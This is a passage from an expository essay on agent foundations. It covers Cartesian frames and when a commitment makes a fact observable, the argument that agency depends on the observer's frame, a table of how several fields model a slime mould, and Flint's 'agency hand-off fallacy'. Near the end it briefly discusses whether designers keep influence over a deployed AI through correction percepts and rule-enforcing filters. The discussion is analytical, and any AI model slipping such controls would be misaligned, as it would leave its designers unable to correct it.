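The program still controls whether the warehouse accepts the order, but it can no longer observe who the customer is. To do so, it would need the option it has given up, "accept only Ames", which acts like "accept both" for Ames and like "refuse both" for Brook. The customer's name may still appear in the program's input, but the program can't act on it. If the program also gives up "refuse both", it has only one option left, and the customer becomes observable again in the trivial sense.

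A commitment never to accept Ames, by contrast, leaves the customer observable. The remaining options are "refuse both" and "accept only Brook", and every combination of these two is one of them.

The difference matches the splicing test for product form. If the environments are finitely many percepts and each world records the percept and the action, then a non-empty set of policies has product form exactly when an agent that commits to it can still observe every percept. Garrabrant does not make this connection, but it follows from the definitions.

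A commitment can also make a fact observable in a non-trivial way. Suppose a frame covers a robot's whole day. In the morning the robot either works or charges, and its battery is low at noon only if it worked and the day was busy. On a busy day, the robot's choice determines whether the battery is low at noon, so this fact is not observable in the frame, even if the robot has a perfect battery gauge. If the robot commits to working in the morning, the noon reading depends only on how busy the day is. The fact is then observable, as long as the robot can still choose any response to each reading.

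### How much detail the worlds contain

The number of options and environments depends on how much detail the worlds include. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment, and two environments as the same if every option leads to the same world in both.

In one example, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. There are four environments, because the available fruit is either oranges or apples, and chocolate may or may not be available. If the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys its snack (2 for either fruit, 3 for chocolate), the kind of fruit no longer matters, and only two environments remain.

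The same rule applies to percepts that never occur. If E contains no environment in which the robot meets a person, policies that differ only at "person ahead" have identical rows, and the 27 memoryless policies reduce to 9 options. The designer's choice of environments therefore determines whether "wait" and "go" at that percept count as different options.

Cartesian frames describe what an agent could do, without predicting or recommending a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for future work, so the framework as they present it cannot express limits on averages. It derives its versions of percepts and actions, but makes the large assumption that the set A is given and the agent is free to choose from it. Emmy will take only one of her options, and a frame doesn't explain in what sense she could have taken the others.

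### Does agency depend on the boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires a prior choice by the observer.

An agent must have a boundary. A person using a stick to feel their way could count the stick as part of their body or as part of their surroundings. In a learning system, the boundary could include a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The same machine has a stochastic policy if the random-number generator is inside the boundary, but its policy can be deterministic if the generator is outside and its numbers are percepts. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that even the optimal policy can depend on where the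 boundary is.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. The variables included in a causal model can determine whether a method for detecting agents finds one.

The remaining conditions are that an agent has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, so some further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. It is similarly unclear what counts as adaptation. The robot with the three-row table adapts in the sense that it does different things at different percepts, but its table never changes.

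Abel and colleagues describe the argument as philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames, and a proof, for later work. For the percept-action model, the boundary matters more than the other conditions because moving it can change the sets of percepts and actions, and therefore which policies and permitted-action maps exist. A dispute over whether a thermostat has a real goal changes none of these and may be only about words. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other conditions, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

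Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples do not establish this. Even though several boundaries may be possible, a designer who wants to know whether the robot will hit someone has good reason to draw one around the whole machine. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, develops this idea by comparing how different fields model the same systems. One of them is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path to food through a maze:

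| Field | Model of the slime mould | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory | feedback loops that correct deviations from a target | in a minimal sense |
| Cognitive science | reactions to chemical gradients, with no memory or represented goals | no |
| Developmental biology | regions with local goals that coordinate with their neighbours | yes |
| Computer science | a distributed search for short paths | no |

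According to Hallgren, each field uses the concept of agency where it helps make the predictions the field wants. Fields also draw the boundary between agent and environment differently. Control theory draws it at the sensors and actuators, while behavioural economics sets it through the design of the experiment, because the experimenter decides what participants know and can choose.

Hallgren calls the comparison illustrative and presents each field through an imagined spokesperson, so actual researchers within a field may vary more in their views than the comparison suggests. Hallgren also says that different predictions about the slime mould succeed in different settings, but describes no experiment that tests them against one another.

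### Is an agent one fixed policy?

The argument about adaptation draws on a theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Abel and colleagues prove that, for every agent and environment, infinitely many sets of history-based policies exclude the agent but can reproduce its behaviour if a rule switches between the policies in a set as the history grows. They interpret this switching as a search through the set, and treat such a search as the sign of learning in an agent's behaviour.

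By this standard, whether the robot is searching depends on which policies are in the set. If the set contains "always go", "always wait" and "always charge", the robot can be described as switching to "always wait" when a person appears and back to "always go" when the aisle is clear. As long as all three percepts keep arriving, it never settles on one of these policies, so it never stops searching. If the set contains the robot's own table, it has nothing to search for.

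The theorem therefore doesn't show that every agent learns in the ordinary sense. Abel and colleagues say only that one can understand an agent as if it were searching. Once someone has chosen the set, such as all possible settings of a neural network, the question of whether the agent ever settles has a definite answer. They define continual reinforcement learning as the kind of problem in which the best agents never settle.

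In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) argues that people who think in terms of agents tend to assume a policy that never changes. Flint grants that this assumption works well for a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs the same program every time, but it works less well for people. For example, someone who puts off a tax return because it can be done just as well next week overlooks that delaying strengthens the habit of delay.

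Flint's main concern is that designers who expect a powerful AI system to have an unchanging decision procedure will build it that way and overlook other designs. They then have to hand over influence to the system when they build it, so it seems they must either solve a wide range of philosophical and technical problems first or release a powerful system without being certain that they would approve of what it does. Flint calls this a false dichotomy and the reasoning behind it the "agency hand-off fallacy".

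One reply is that a history-based policy already includes learning. A neural network and the rule that updates it after every step together form a single function from histories to actions. That function stays the same, but the agent can respond to the same percept differently on Friday than on Monday. A policy can also respond to corrections if its percepts include messages from the designers, so the model does not imply that the designers' influence ends on release.

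Flint anticipates part of this reply and objects that the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold if every part of a policy can change. This objection is too broad, because the proof that a memoryless policy can be optimal in a Markov decision process compares it with all history-based policies, including those of agents that learn. The objection is stronger for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. If the goals could change arbitrarily at every step, almost any behaviour would be consistent with almost any goals.

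Designers could make the mistake Flint describes even if the reply is right about the mathematics. Flint supports the claim with imagined scenarios, which do not show how common the mistake is.

The reply also covers only changes that depend on the agent's history. If a technician replaces the robot's program overnight and no percept records the change, the robot starts to follow a different function. A designer can add the percept "new program installed" and list the actions permitted after it, but the robot will keep to that list only if the new program contains the same rules or the technician has left in place a filter that enforces them.
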